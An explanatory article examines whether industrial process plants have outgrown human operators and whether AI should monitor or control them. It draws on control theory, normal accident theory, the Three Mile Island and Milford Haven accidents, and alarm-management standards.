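# Whether industrial plants are too complex for human monitoring and can be handed to AI

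## How a plant is controlled, and what the claim says

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works and power stations, turn raw materials into products by chemical or physical change, usually in a continuous flow. Automatic equipment makes most of the small adjustments, while a few operators in a control room watch the process on screens and intervene when something goes wrong. A large plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops, and during an upset alarms can arrive faster than the operators can deal with them. Some equipment vendors and engineers conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) should monitor the plant and eventually run at least part of it. Others, including several governments' security agencies, accept using AI for advice but want people to keep control.

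### From the valve to the automatic shutdown

Engineers arrange plant control in layers, with the fastest and simplest at the bottom. A small simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, contains most of them. Downs and Vogel (1993), in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*, described it as a model on which engineers could develop and compare control methods. Four gases, labelled A, C, D and E, react to form two liquid products, G and H:

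A + C + D → G

A + C + E → H

Both reactions give off heat. A condenser and a separator take out the liquid, a stripper purifies it, and a compressor sends the unreacted gas back to the reactor. A purge stream bleeds off some of that gas to keep an inert impurity, B, from building up.

Sensors and valves form the bottom layer. The Tennessee Eastman model has 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables, the quantities that a controller or a person can change directly. Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues list these variables in *Self-Optimizing Control of a Large-Scale Plant*: the four feeds, the purge, the compressor's recycle valve, two liquid flows, a steam flow, two flows of cooling water and the speed of the reactor's agitator. Without control, the process is unstable and drifts away from its operating point.

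Regulatory control prevents this. It consists of feedback loops, each of which holds one quantity, such as a temperature, at a chosen value called the setpoint. Most loops use a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the controller calculates its output u, for example a valve position, as

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

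The first term responds to the present gap. The second responds to the gap accumulated so far, which removes any lasting offset. The third responds to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune the three constants for each loop and often set the third to zero.

Advanced process control sits above these loops and coordinates many setpoints at once. Its best-known form is model predictive control. At each step the software takes a candidate series of moves, Δu, uses a model of the plant to predict the resulting measurements, ŷ, over some period ahead, and searches for the series that minimises

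Σ(ŷ − r)² + λΣ(Δu)²

Here r is the target and λ sets the penalty on abrupt moves. The solution must also stay within limits, such as a maximum pressure. The controller makes only the first move, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. It can account for one valve's effect on a distant vessel, which a single PID loop cannot do, but only while its model matches the plant. Some companies add real-time optimisation on top, which recalculates the most profitable operating point.

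How far a disturbance travels up the layers depends on its kind. If the reactor's cooling water arrives warmer than usual, the temperature loop increases the flow of water without any action from the control room. Larsson and colleagues note that this easily counteracts the change.

A change in the feed's composition is harder to control. The largest feed stream supplies C but also contains almost 50% A, and the two main reactions consume A and C in equal amounts. If the mixture shifts, the flow controller on that stream still shows the correct flow because it measures only quantity. The surplus gas has nothing to react with, so it circulates through the recycle and accumulates. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, ran this disturbance with only the basic loops in service, recalculating every 36 seconds. The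 reactor-pressure alarm came 2.9 hours into the run. At about 6 hours, the pressure reached 3,000 kPa and the plant tripped (shut down automatically).

The plant depends on its operator between the alarm and the automatic shutdown. Engineers set the alarm limits inside the shutdown limits to give the operator time to respond, in this case about three hours. The alarm shows that the pressure is high but not why. The cause could be a cooling fault, a sticking valve, a faulty sensor or a change in the feed, and each needs a different response. An operator who recognises the feed problem can correct the proportions or cut production while looking for the source, but one who mistakenly blames a valve may use up the three hours.

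The last layer is the safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement reaches a hard limit. Besides the pressure limit, the Tennessee Eastman model has limits for reactor temperature (175 °C) and for the liquid levels in three vessels. International standards govern how reliable such equipment must be. A trip protects people and machinery, but the company loses production and must then restart the plant, whereas a driverless metro train that meets a problem can stop and wait. Alhazmi points out that process-safety incidents concentrate in start-ups and shutdowns.

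### What automation leaves to people

In 1996, long before anyone tried AI on this upset, the control engineer N. L. Ricker published a scheme for the Tennessee Eastman plant that could handle it. The scheme supplements the basic loops with composition trims, which correct the reactor feed when its composition drifts, and overrides, which reduce production as the plant nears a limit. With both in service, the simulated plant ran through the same disturbance for the full 48 hours. Alhazmi switched them off to create an abnormal situation, meaning a state outside the conditions for which engineers designed the automatic controls. Whether a feed change is abnormal therefore depends on the control scheme, and a company can reduce the number of abnormal situations by ordinary engineering.

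More elaborate control is not always worth the effort. Larsson and colleagues review work in which Ricker and a co-author compared nonlinear model predictive control with simple loops on the same plant. For the easier disturbances, the improvement seemed too small to justify the design effort. The harder cases would have required several overrides, and predictive control might have been preferable there. Ricker later concluded that predictive control had little, if any, advantage on this process. Results from one small simulated plant cannot settle the matter for a refinery, but they suggest that AI has little room to improve routine regulation.

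Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz, in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*, find much the same division of labour in real plants. Basic control is highly automated, while operators coordinate the automatic functions, supervise predictive control where it exists, and respond to alarms. They also walk through the plant to take samples and look for faults that the instruments don't detect. Present automation cannot handle most abnormal events without operators, who usually have to decide what to do in limited time and with limited situation awareness, meaning an incomplete grasp of what the plant is doing, why, and what will happen next.

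Some work remains with people because it concerns the whole site. Human planners schedule production, with varying help from software, and engineers and managers weigh output against cost and wear. Starting up a plant also requires coordination across many machines. In the trade magazine POWER, Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, gives the example of an offshore oil field whose pumps and compressors must be restarted in an exact order while well pressures change from day to day. One wrong step can lead to the loss of up to a week of production.

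Operators also do some routine control by hand because the existing software does it badly. At an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, they spent years adjusting two valves on a distillation column by hand because the control system could not manage them well, according to Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*. The automation company Yokogawa later put an AI controller on those valves. In an interview in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The impact of AI on industry* (2023), Yokogawa said it was targeting the parts of the plant where operators had to use their own judgement and enter values themselves. This use of AI is more modest than handling emergencies, and the case for it does not depend on operators being overwhelmed by the plant.

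### Three claims in one

The case for handing plants to AI combines three claims: people cannot keep track of the plant, AI can do it better, and AI can therefore have authority to act. Each could be true while the others are false. Whether a plant can be handed over also depends on the kind of AI. Fault-detection models learn normal operation from past data and flag departures from it. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A language-model agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, connected to plant data and a set of permitted actions.

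Vendors state the first claim most forcefully. Colin Hams, an offering manager at the automation company Honeywell, told customers in 2026 that operators can supervise hundreds of variables when the plant is steady but can actively monitor only three to five during a start-up or an upset. Hams added that manual interventions can rise from a few an hour to hundreds. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports these figures without citing a study, and Hams was presenting a product meant to relieve the problem. Borghesan and colleagues, university researchers, start instead from a future shortage of qualified staff. A plant with too few operators may need automation even if a full crew could follow it. They accept that human error causes most upsets, but attribute most operator errors to faults in the organisation or in the design of the system. If they are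 right, better displays and fewer needless alarms might also help.

AI could even add to the operators' burden. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries say that AI usually makes the whole system more complex, and that its false alarms can distract operators and lead them into further errors. Their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, which is known as operational technology.

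Vendors and researchers offer different kinds of evidence for the second claim, that AI follows the plant better. Honeywell (2026) reported that in several pilots its software predicted alarm incidents five to ten minutes ahead on average. Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, tested language-model agents on simulated upsets and argues that they can manage abnormal situations without a person. The study compared the agents with engineered control logic, not human operators, so it cannot show that AI does the job better than people do. Tathagata Basu, a general manager at Honeywell, warned in 2024 that AI bases its decisions on historical information and has none to use when an event has never happened before. That is a serious weakness in a tool for abnormal situations, although it applies most to models that learn only from one plant's records.

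The third claim has changed quickly. In the same 2024 talk, reported in Control Global's *AI-assisted operators become future-ready* (2024), Basu said, "At no point are we advocating for autonomy in the process plant." By June 2026 the head of Honeywell's process automation business was announcing that a new product "brings autonomous control rooms into production", after a demonstration at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell sells the system, and Borouge's chief operating officer promoted the project in the same announcement. An interview published by ManufacturingTomorrow describes the pilot more narrowly, limiting it to a furnace and a gas redistillation unit in specific failure scenarios. Two months after the announcement, Honeywell's Ford argued in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (2026) that technical capability may soon exceed the responsibility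 that companies are willing to give it.

CISA and its partners oppose a broad transfer of authority to AI. Their voluntary guidance advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and they write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies are responsible for infrastructure security and gain nothing when a plant saves steam, so their caution reflects an interest too. But several vendors take a similar position. Koch, of Siemens Energy, wants human operators to retain final authority and regards fully autonomous operation as a long-term vision. A Yokogawa consultant told Chemical Processing that a person must remain in the loop in case the AI goes wrong. The software vendor AVEVA writes in *The biggest obstacle to the refinery of the future* that autonomous systems elevate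 human control rather than remove it.

Even if the first two claims hold, the third does not follow from them. A system may notice more than a person does and still choose a dangerous action when it is wrong. The plants that are hardest for people to follow are also likely to be among the hardest to automate. Borghesan and colleagues expect the cost of automating a task to rise steeply with its complexity. They judge that a company could already run an air separation unit, a comparatively simple plant, with nobody in attendance, but that running a pulp and paper mill this way is beyond current technology.

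### Degrees of delegation

A company can give an AI system any role from issuing warnings to running the plant alone, and it can move between these roles in stages. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* describes how Yokogawa did this at ENEOS. Yokogawa first trained the controller on a simulator. Operators then carried out the AI's suggested moves themselves. Finally, the controller operated the valves directly, with safeguards and a fallback procedure. The chemical company Evonik plans a similar progression with Siemens, from advice to automatic action within defined safety boundaries.

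| Degree | What the AI system does | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Flags a fault or predicts an alarm | Diagnoses, decides and acts | Alarm prediction at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery (Ford) |
| Advise | Suggests a cause or a response | Decides and acts | The trial stage at ENEOS (Chemical Processing) |
| Act after approval | Prepares an action and waits | Accepts or rejects each action | A setpoint change that takes effect once the operator confirms it |
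| Act alone within limits | Chooses and carries out permitted actions | Watches and can take over | Replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value (Control Global) |
| Act alone with no person on watch | Runs the process and responds to faults | Is absent or busy elsewhere | No established example in a complex chemical plant |

Detection and advice are both decision support, because the system cannot act on the process. Strict delegation begins when the system acts without approval. Plants have long delegated in this sense, since a PID loop has always acted alone within limits. AI changes the range of situations in which a machine may select the action, and how easily an engineer can predict that action.

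The industry usually rates plant automation on a scale from ARC Advisory Group, a market research firm. At level 0, people make every decision and perform every function. Level 1, operations assistance, gives them information to support their decisions. Level 2 is regulatory automation, such as PID loops. At level 3, the controls also detect some abnormal conditions and respond by programmed rules, but people must stand by for anything unexpected. For example, a batch controller may stop making a product that is out of specification. At level 4, select autonomy, a system might detect a failing pump and switch to the standby, after which people make the repair. At level 5, the operation may need no human intervention, and ARC's example is self-driving haul trucks in mining.

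These levels describe how much of an operation runs by itself, not how much authority an AI system has. Systems act alone at levels 2, 3 and 4, and no level describes a system that acts only after approval. A plant can climb the scale with little or no AI. Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer wrote *Achieving Autonomous Operations* for two associations of plant users, drawing on careers at Cargill, Nobian and Shell. They redefine level 4 to mean that selected process units run autonomously between planned shutdowns, and level 5 to mean that all of them do, with no unexpected stops from broken equipment. In their worked example, a chemical company reaches level 3 by adding model predictive control. It reaches level 4 with software that recognises whether the plant is starting up, running normally or shutting down, and responds accordingly. For level 5, it adds backup strategies for failed instruments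 and control loops that adapt to changing conditions. None of these steps necessarily requires machine learning.

Companies' self-assessments on the ARC scale should be read with caution. In a survey of 400 senior executives, energy and chemical companies rated themselves 3.52 out of 5 on average, Chemical Processing reports. Schneider Electric, which sells automation equipment, commissioned the survey, according to Chemical Engineering. Automation Magazine reports that 8% of the British organisations claimed full autonomy, the lowest share among the 12 countries. Taken literally, these answers mean that at least 8% of the organisations surveyed in each country run plants that may need no human intervention. That is hard to reconcile with the account of Sundeep Ravande, whose company sells software to such plants and who told Chemical Processing that many customers still work with paper,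 binders and walkie-talkies. ARC Advisory Group itself expects different parts of one plant to be at different levels, so a single score for a whole company can hide large differences. The Borouge pilot, for example, fits ARC's description of level 4, but only for a furnace and a redistillation unit in certain failure scenarios, and the rest of the site may be at a different level.

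## Whether plants have become more complex

People who say that plants have outgrown their operators may mean that plants now have more variables (such as temperatures, flows and valve positions), that their parts affect one another more, or that operators have less time to respond to a disturbance. A site that only stores liquids can have thousands of readings and still be easy to run, because the tanks do not affect one another and their levels change slowly. A small reactor that gives off heat may have 30 instruments and leave its operator only a few minutes to respond.

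Borghesan and colleagues judge that the number of variables matters less than how the plant's parts are connected. The features that they say make a plant hard to run include recycle streams that span many units, heat exchange between units, shared utilities such as steam, small or scarce buffer tanks, and a lack of spare equipment. Frequent product changes and variable raw materials also make it harder. Control-room consultants Ian Nimmo and John Moscatelli describe the same problem for operators in Chemical Processing's *Accurately Determine Console Operator Workload*. A unit that draws its feed from one tank and sends its product to another is usually much easier to run than one that takes hot feed straight from its neighbour and passes its product straight to the next unit.

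A buffer tank connects interaction with time. If a tank has free volume V, and liquid enters at a rate F_in and leaves at F_out, it fills after

t = V / (F_in − F_out)

Suppose a tank between two units has 60 m³ of free space, and the downstream unit stops while 40 m³ an hour still arrives. The operator has an hour and a half to find the problem or slow the upstream unit. If the company removes the tank to save money, the upstream unit must cut its output almost immediately whenever the downstream unit stops. The plant then has fewer instruments but is harder to run.

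### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means trouble spreads quickly, because the process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order and there is little slack.

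Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia summary of the theory, gives a chemical plant as an example of complex interaction because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and most decisions can wait.

Perrow argues that small failures keep happening because no equipment, procedure or person is perfect. Designers add alarms and backups for the failures they foresee, but in a complex system two or more small failures can combine in a way that nobody foresaw and that misleads the operators. Tight coupling then lets the trouble spread before the operators can correct their mistake. Extra safety devices may not help, because they also fail and interact. Perrow calls the result a system accident, or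 a normal accident, because the possibility is built into the system. Such accidents are rare, and far less common than failures of single components, which people could have prevented.

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up, its pressure rose and a relief valve opened. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds into the accident. So far the equipment had worked as designed.

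At Three Mile Island, a relief valve that should have closed after 13 seconds stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), explains that the light showed only which signal the valve had received, not its position. The pipe below the valve was unusually hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the operators were used to high readings there. Meanwhile, two other valves were closed and blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed.

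The main readings also contradicted each other. Pressure in the cooling system was falling, as it would if water were escaping. But the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates that pressure, as it would if there were too much water. The level was rising because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and more than half of the core melted.

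Perrow counts four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. The design also left little time at the start, because without feedwater the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes in two other designs, according to Perrow. But speed explains only part of the accident. For more than two hours, the operators could have stopped the leak by closing a single backup valve, but they lacked an explanation that would have led them to close it.

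### Was the accident unavoidable?

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island placed more weight on failings that people could have corrected. It found that deficient training had left the operators unprepared, and that their mistakes turned a minor incident into a serious accident. The commissioners called such an accident "eventually inevitable", as Physics Today reported, meaning inevitable given the faults in training, procedures and control-room design. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, goes further and argues that management failures readily explain the accident.

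Perrow's own account contains some of the best evidence for this view. The kind of relief valve that failed at Three Mile Island had already failed at least 11 times at other plants. In September 1977 one stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency pumps. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers, but it did so only after the Three Mile Island accident.

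Perrow answers that a warning stands out only once people know the outcome. American nuclear companies were sending their regulator about 2,000 event reports a year. Even the lesson was hard to draw. The new instructions proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the rule went back to something close to the old one. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the operators, but a weaker argument that nobody could have foreseen the accident, because several engineers had.

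A second group of critics studied organisations that run hazardous technology with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others called them high-reliability organisations. They credited the low number of accidents to habits such as looking constantly for small failures, distrusting simple explanations and letting the people with the most expertise decide. On this view, a company can run a complex plant safely if it is organised well enough.

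Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagrees with both camps. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she, Dulac and colleagues argue that the high-reliability researchers chose organisations with good safety records and then assumed that the habits they saw there were the cause. Those organisations had stable, well-understood technology, and safety was a large part of their purpose, whereas a chemical company has to make chemicals and compete on price. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft.

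Leveson and colleagues argue, against Perrow, that complexity and coupling belong to a particular design, so it makes no sense to assign one level to a whole industry. They note that commercial aircraft, which Perrow rated as complex and tightly coupled, have very few accidents. They also cite the high accident rates of refineries and chemical plants as evidence against Perrow's low rating for manufacturing, but this example is weaker because he put chemical plants in the dangerous group. A more serious problem is that Perrow's ratings may partly reflect how often each kind of system was already known to have accidents, as he admitted in a footnote they quote. This would make his theory partly circular.

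Few researchers have tested normal accident theory with data, according to *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link between a refinery's available resources and its reliability (p = 0.01). This fits the idea that spare resources loosen coupling, but it also fits the simpler explanation that refineries with more money maintain their equipment better.

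The theory also covers few cases, as Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory*. Perrow concedes much of this criticism, writing that neither the Bhopal chemical leak nor the Chernobyl explosion was truly a system accident. The two properties are still useful for a plant, because an engineer can check a particular design for hidden interactions and missing slack without deciding whether accidents are inevitable.

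### What one operator has to match

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, provides a more mathematical reason to doubt that one person can control a complex plant. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby proved that a regulator can counter varied disturbances only if its own responses are varied enough, a result he called the law of requisite variety.

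Let D be the disturbance, R the regulator's response and E the outcome. Entropy, written H, measures the variety of each in bits, so eight equally likely disturbances amount to 3 bits. In the extended form given in *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, the law is

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. K is buffering, the variety that the plant absorbs without any response.

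The proof starts by writing the joint entropy of D and R in two ways, which gives H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). It then assumes that when the response is fixed, the plant passes the disturbances through to the outcome, apart from what the buffering absorbs, so H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K. Finally, knowing R cannot increase the uncertainty about E, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R). Combining these three relations gives the law.

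Suppose an operator has only two responses, worth 1 bit, to the eight disturbances, and the plant has no buffering. At least 2 bits of variety then remain, equivalent to four equally likely outcomes. If the plant itself absorbs 2 bits, two well-chosen responses may be enough to keep the outcome constant.

H(D) depends on the disturbances and their probabilities, so a plant with 5,000 measurements does not necessarily need an operator with 5,000 responses. A hundred sensors that all register the same cooling failure do not increase H(D). The regulator also includes the PID loops, the overrides and the safety instrumented system, so the operator has to deal only with the disturbances these do not handle. The outcome does not have to be constant either, since any pressure within safe limits is acceptable.

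The law does mean that a regulator cannot counter more variety than it can receive and pass on as information. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of 50 rudder positions every second. Together these orders carry about 6.3 bits a second, so that is the most disturbance from wind, traffic and shoals that the bridge could fully counter. A plant operator could reach a similar limit during an upset with many possible causes, each needing a different response.

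The law applies to any kind of regulator, so an AI system has the same limit. Software may process far more readings than a person, but it cannot distinguish between conditions that produce the same readings. At Three Mile Island, the panel light looked the same whether the valve had closed or had stuck open after receiving the signal to close. To tell the two apart, software would have needed other readings as well, such as the temperature of the pipe below the valve.

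### 41 measurements and 820 pairs

Combining readings looks impossible if every combination matters. The 41 measurements of the Tennessee Eastman model form 41 × 40 / 2 = 820 pairs, which is already more than any operator can watch, and 10,660 groups of three.

In normal operation, however, most of the measurements move together. Whatever mass enters the plant must leave it or accumulate, and the heat from the reactions must go somewhere. If production rises by 5%, the feeds, the product flow and the cooling all rise too, so the production rate alone explains much of the change in many readings. The proportion of product G to product H explains some of the rest. An engineer can write the 41 readings, x, as

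x ≈ x̄ + t₁p₁ + t₂p₂ + … + tₖpₖ

Here x̄ is the list of usual values, each p is a fixed pattern across the 41 readings, and each t is the strength of that pattern at a given moment. The number of patterns, k, is usually far smaller than 41. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds such patterns in past data.

A fault breaks the pattern by adding a new cause or cutting an existing connection. For example, a pipe might have a flow meter at each end, with both meters normally reading between 90 and 110 tonnes an hour and rising and falling together. If one reads 104 and the other 96, an alarm on either meter alone would not sound, because both values are within the normal range. But the difference between them is abnormal, so the pipe may be leaking or one of the meters may be wrong.

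Control loops can hide a fault in the same way. When dirt builds up in a cooler, the temperature loop opens the cooling-water valve further and the temperature stays at its setpoint. Until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb, the fault shows up only when the temperature and valve position are read together.

Faults can also combine. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many for anyone to write and rehearse a procedure for each. This part of Perrow's argument holds up best. A plant that is simple to follow on an ordinary day can be very hard to understand during an upset, even with no added instruments.

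### What has changed over the years

No good public data series tracks the number of instruments or control loops per operator, heat integration, or buffer stocks over the decades. There are only a few snapshots and accounts from individual sites.

David Strobhar of the Center for Operator Performance, a collaboration between industry and universities, collected figures for 77 control-room positions. The average was 172.5 loops per position and the median 170, with a standard deviation of 74.7. Strobhar says that distributed control systems, the networked computers that replaced panels of separate instruments, have let each operator cover more of the plant. This is plausible, but his figures cover only one period, so they can't be used to measure how much the number has grown. Many plants use a rule that one operator can handle about 200 loops, or 280 at most. Nimmo and Moscatelli searched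 for the study behind this rule and found none.

The clearest numbers on maintenance staffing come from one refinery. John Rezabek recalls in Control Global's *Were the past century's modernization projects really about headcount?* (2018) that it once had six supervisors and 19 technicians for its instruments. Thirty years later it had one supervisor and five technicians, although new units for removing sulphur had increased the number of control loops. Modern instruments are more reliable and need less attention, so the workload did not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of loops.

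Companies have also moved operators from small control rooms beside each unit into central ones. *Effective Control Center Design for a Better Operating Environment* (1999) gives safety as one reason, since an explosion could kill people in a control room next to the equipment. Another reason is cost, as Nimmo and Moscatelli estimate that removing one round-the-clock post saves about $500,000 a year. But according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, operators in a central room can lose their hands-on overview of the plant, and communication often suffers.

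Two refineries that Nimmo and Moscatelli advised show how much safe staffing levels depend on the organisation. At one, they judged that the company could safely cut control-room positions by 30%, and by another 12% after improving its management. The manager of the other hoped to halve its control-room positions. The workload would have been high, but no higher than some other sites handled successfully. The obstacles were poor training, procedures, communication and teamwork, and the company decided to improve these first.

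Most of the evidence on physical plants concerns companies' motives for making them more complex. Borghesan and colleagues explain that most of the features that make a plant complex exist to save money or to make it more efficient and flexible, so companies have a steady reason to add them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising* reports that companies have placed equipment closer together to save land, energy and piping. This exposes more equipment to a single fire or explosion, but it does not necessarily make the process harder to follow. Perrow says that almost all risky systems have become simpler or more loosely coupled over time, but that competition pushes American companies to run theirs harder.

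Retirements may matter as much as any change in the equipment. In its paper *Operator performance*, Emerson, which sells control systems, says that less experienced operators are often replacing experienced ones. Retirements are also part of the staff shortage that concerns Borghesan and colleagues. Neither paper gives figures.

Many operators probably now oversee more equipment than their predecessors did. The evidence that the processes themselves have become more complex is much weaker. Giving each operator more equipment to oversee is also a staffing decision, which a company can reverse by adding an operator.

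### Making the plant simpler

A company can also make the plant less complex. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who advised the British company ICI on safety, argued from the 1970s that engineers should remove hazards where they can, before adding equipment to control them. He called this inherently safer design and summed it up as "What you don't have, can't leak." Engineers can keep less of a dangerous substance on site, replace it with a safer one, use it at lower temperature or pressure, or build a simpler plant that gives people fewer chances to make mistakes.

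Leveson and colleagues support the same order of priorities, ranking backup equipment and protective systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Eliminating a hazard is usually cheaper and works better, and separating parts of the plant can make it safer without making it more complex. This answers Perrow's point that every safety device adds something else that can fail.

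Before the accident at Three Mile Island, reactors there and at similar plants could keep running when the turbine stopped, which avoided expensive downtime but relied on the relief valve. Perrow reports that Babcock & Wilcox changed the design after the accident so that the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did. The owners lost some production, but their operators depended less on that valve.

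Borghesan and colleagues suggest that extra storage or a spare unit could let fewer people run a plant with existing automation. But a larger buffer tank, which gives operators more time, also holds more material. At Bhopal, India, in 1984, a pesticide plant released methyl isocyanate, a toxic intermediate that it kept in storage. Perrow puts the deaths at between 4,000 and 10,000. Making the substance only as the next stage needs it would leave far less to escape, but it would also tie the two stages tightly together. A larger tank is a cheap way to gain time when it holds water or a harmless product, but for a substance as lethal as methyl isocyanate, a small stock is safer even if the process becomes harder to control.

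Engineers can make most of these choices cheaply only before construction. In an existing plant, moving pipes and adding tanks may require a long shutdown, so changing the control room is often easier.

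## How much an operator can monitor

The best-known case of alarms overwhelming a control room is the explosion at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The operators' difficulties began about five hours before the explosion, and alarms were only one of them, so the alarm count from the last 11 minutes is not enough evidence that people cannot keep up with such a plant.

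### Five hours at Milford Haven

A thunderstorm passed over the refinery between 7:20 and 9:00 that morning. According to the accident database of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lightning cut the power for 0.4 seconds and caused further dips, which repeatedly tripped pumps and coolers. Safety valves on the crude distillation column opened, and a lightning strike set fire to the vapour they released. During the morning, staff shut down the crude unit and every unit in the cracking plant it fed except the fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oils into lighter ones for fuel.

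The cracker briefly lost its feed between 7:47 and 8:00, and its flows were unsteady when the feed came back. The outlet valve of one of its columns, the debutaniser, had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The operators therefore kept pumping flammable liquid into the column, and the liquid could leave only through the pressure-relief system. From there it went to the flare system, the pipes that carry waste gas away for burning.

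A compressor on the cracker then shut down, sending a large amount of vapour to the flare as well. The drum that separates liquid from gas in the flare system overfilled. Liquid entered its outlet pipe, which was corroded and not designed to carry liquid, and the pipe broke at a bend. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped. Thirty seconds later, a heater about 110 metres away ignited the cloud.

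The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously, partly because few staff were at work on a Sunday. The fires burned for two and a half days. About 10% of Britain's refining capacity was out of service for four and a half months, and the Joint Research Centre puts the cost of the damage and lost business at $148 million in 1994 money.

HSE's investigators found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds:

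11 × 60 s / 275 = 2.4 s

Even if the operators had divided the alarms perfectly, each would have had 4.8 seconds per alarm. That is too short for anyone to complete the steps Chemical Engineering lists for responding to one: notice the alarm, investigate the cause, decide on an action, take it and check that it has worked.

By then, however, the liquid had been building up for hours. Comparing the flow into the debutaniser with the flow out would have exposed the closed valve, but the displays had no process overview to make that comparison easy. HSE recommended such overviews, and training in simple checks of volume and mass. It also criticised poor maintenance, attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and a change that had reduced the flare drum's capacity to handle liquid. With a better display and fewer alarms, the same two people might have found the fault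 while there was still plenty of time.

### The limits and the measured rates

Most companies take their alarm limits from two documents, EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2. EEMUA 191 is a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. Its fourth edition came out in December 2024, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is a standard of the International Society of Automation. The ratings below come from the first edition of EEMUA 191 and apply to the alarms one operator receives.

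| Alarms in ten minutes | As an average in normal operation | In the ten minutes after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Probably too demanding | Should be manageable, unless several alarms need a complex response |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
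| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| More than 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive; operators will probably stop using the alarm system |

The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of process companies and researchers associated with Honeywell, added the ratings for 2 to 5 alarms in normal operation and for 10 to 20 after an upset. The ISA-18.2 standard gives similar figures. It treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood and recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1% of the time. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) considers a flood over only when the rate has fallen below five alarms in ten minutes.

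Measured rates are often higher. An HSE survey found an average of about five alarms in ten minutes. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports the consortium's own survey of 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America, which found an average of 2.3 alarms in ten minutes and a median of 1.77. About a third of the consoles met the target of fewer than one, and another quarter had between one and two.

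Alarm rates were much higher during upsets. Only two of the 37 consoles never exceeded 20 alarms in ten minutes, and those two may have had no serious upset during the survey. Twenty-four consoles (65%) exceeded 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. Rates across the industry were probably higher still, since the member companies acknowledged that their better consoles were more likely to have usable data.

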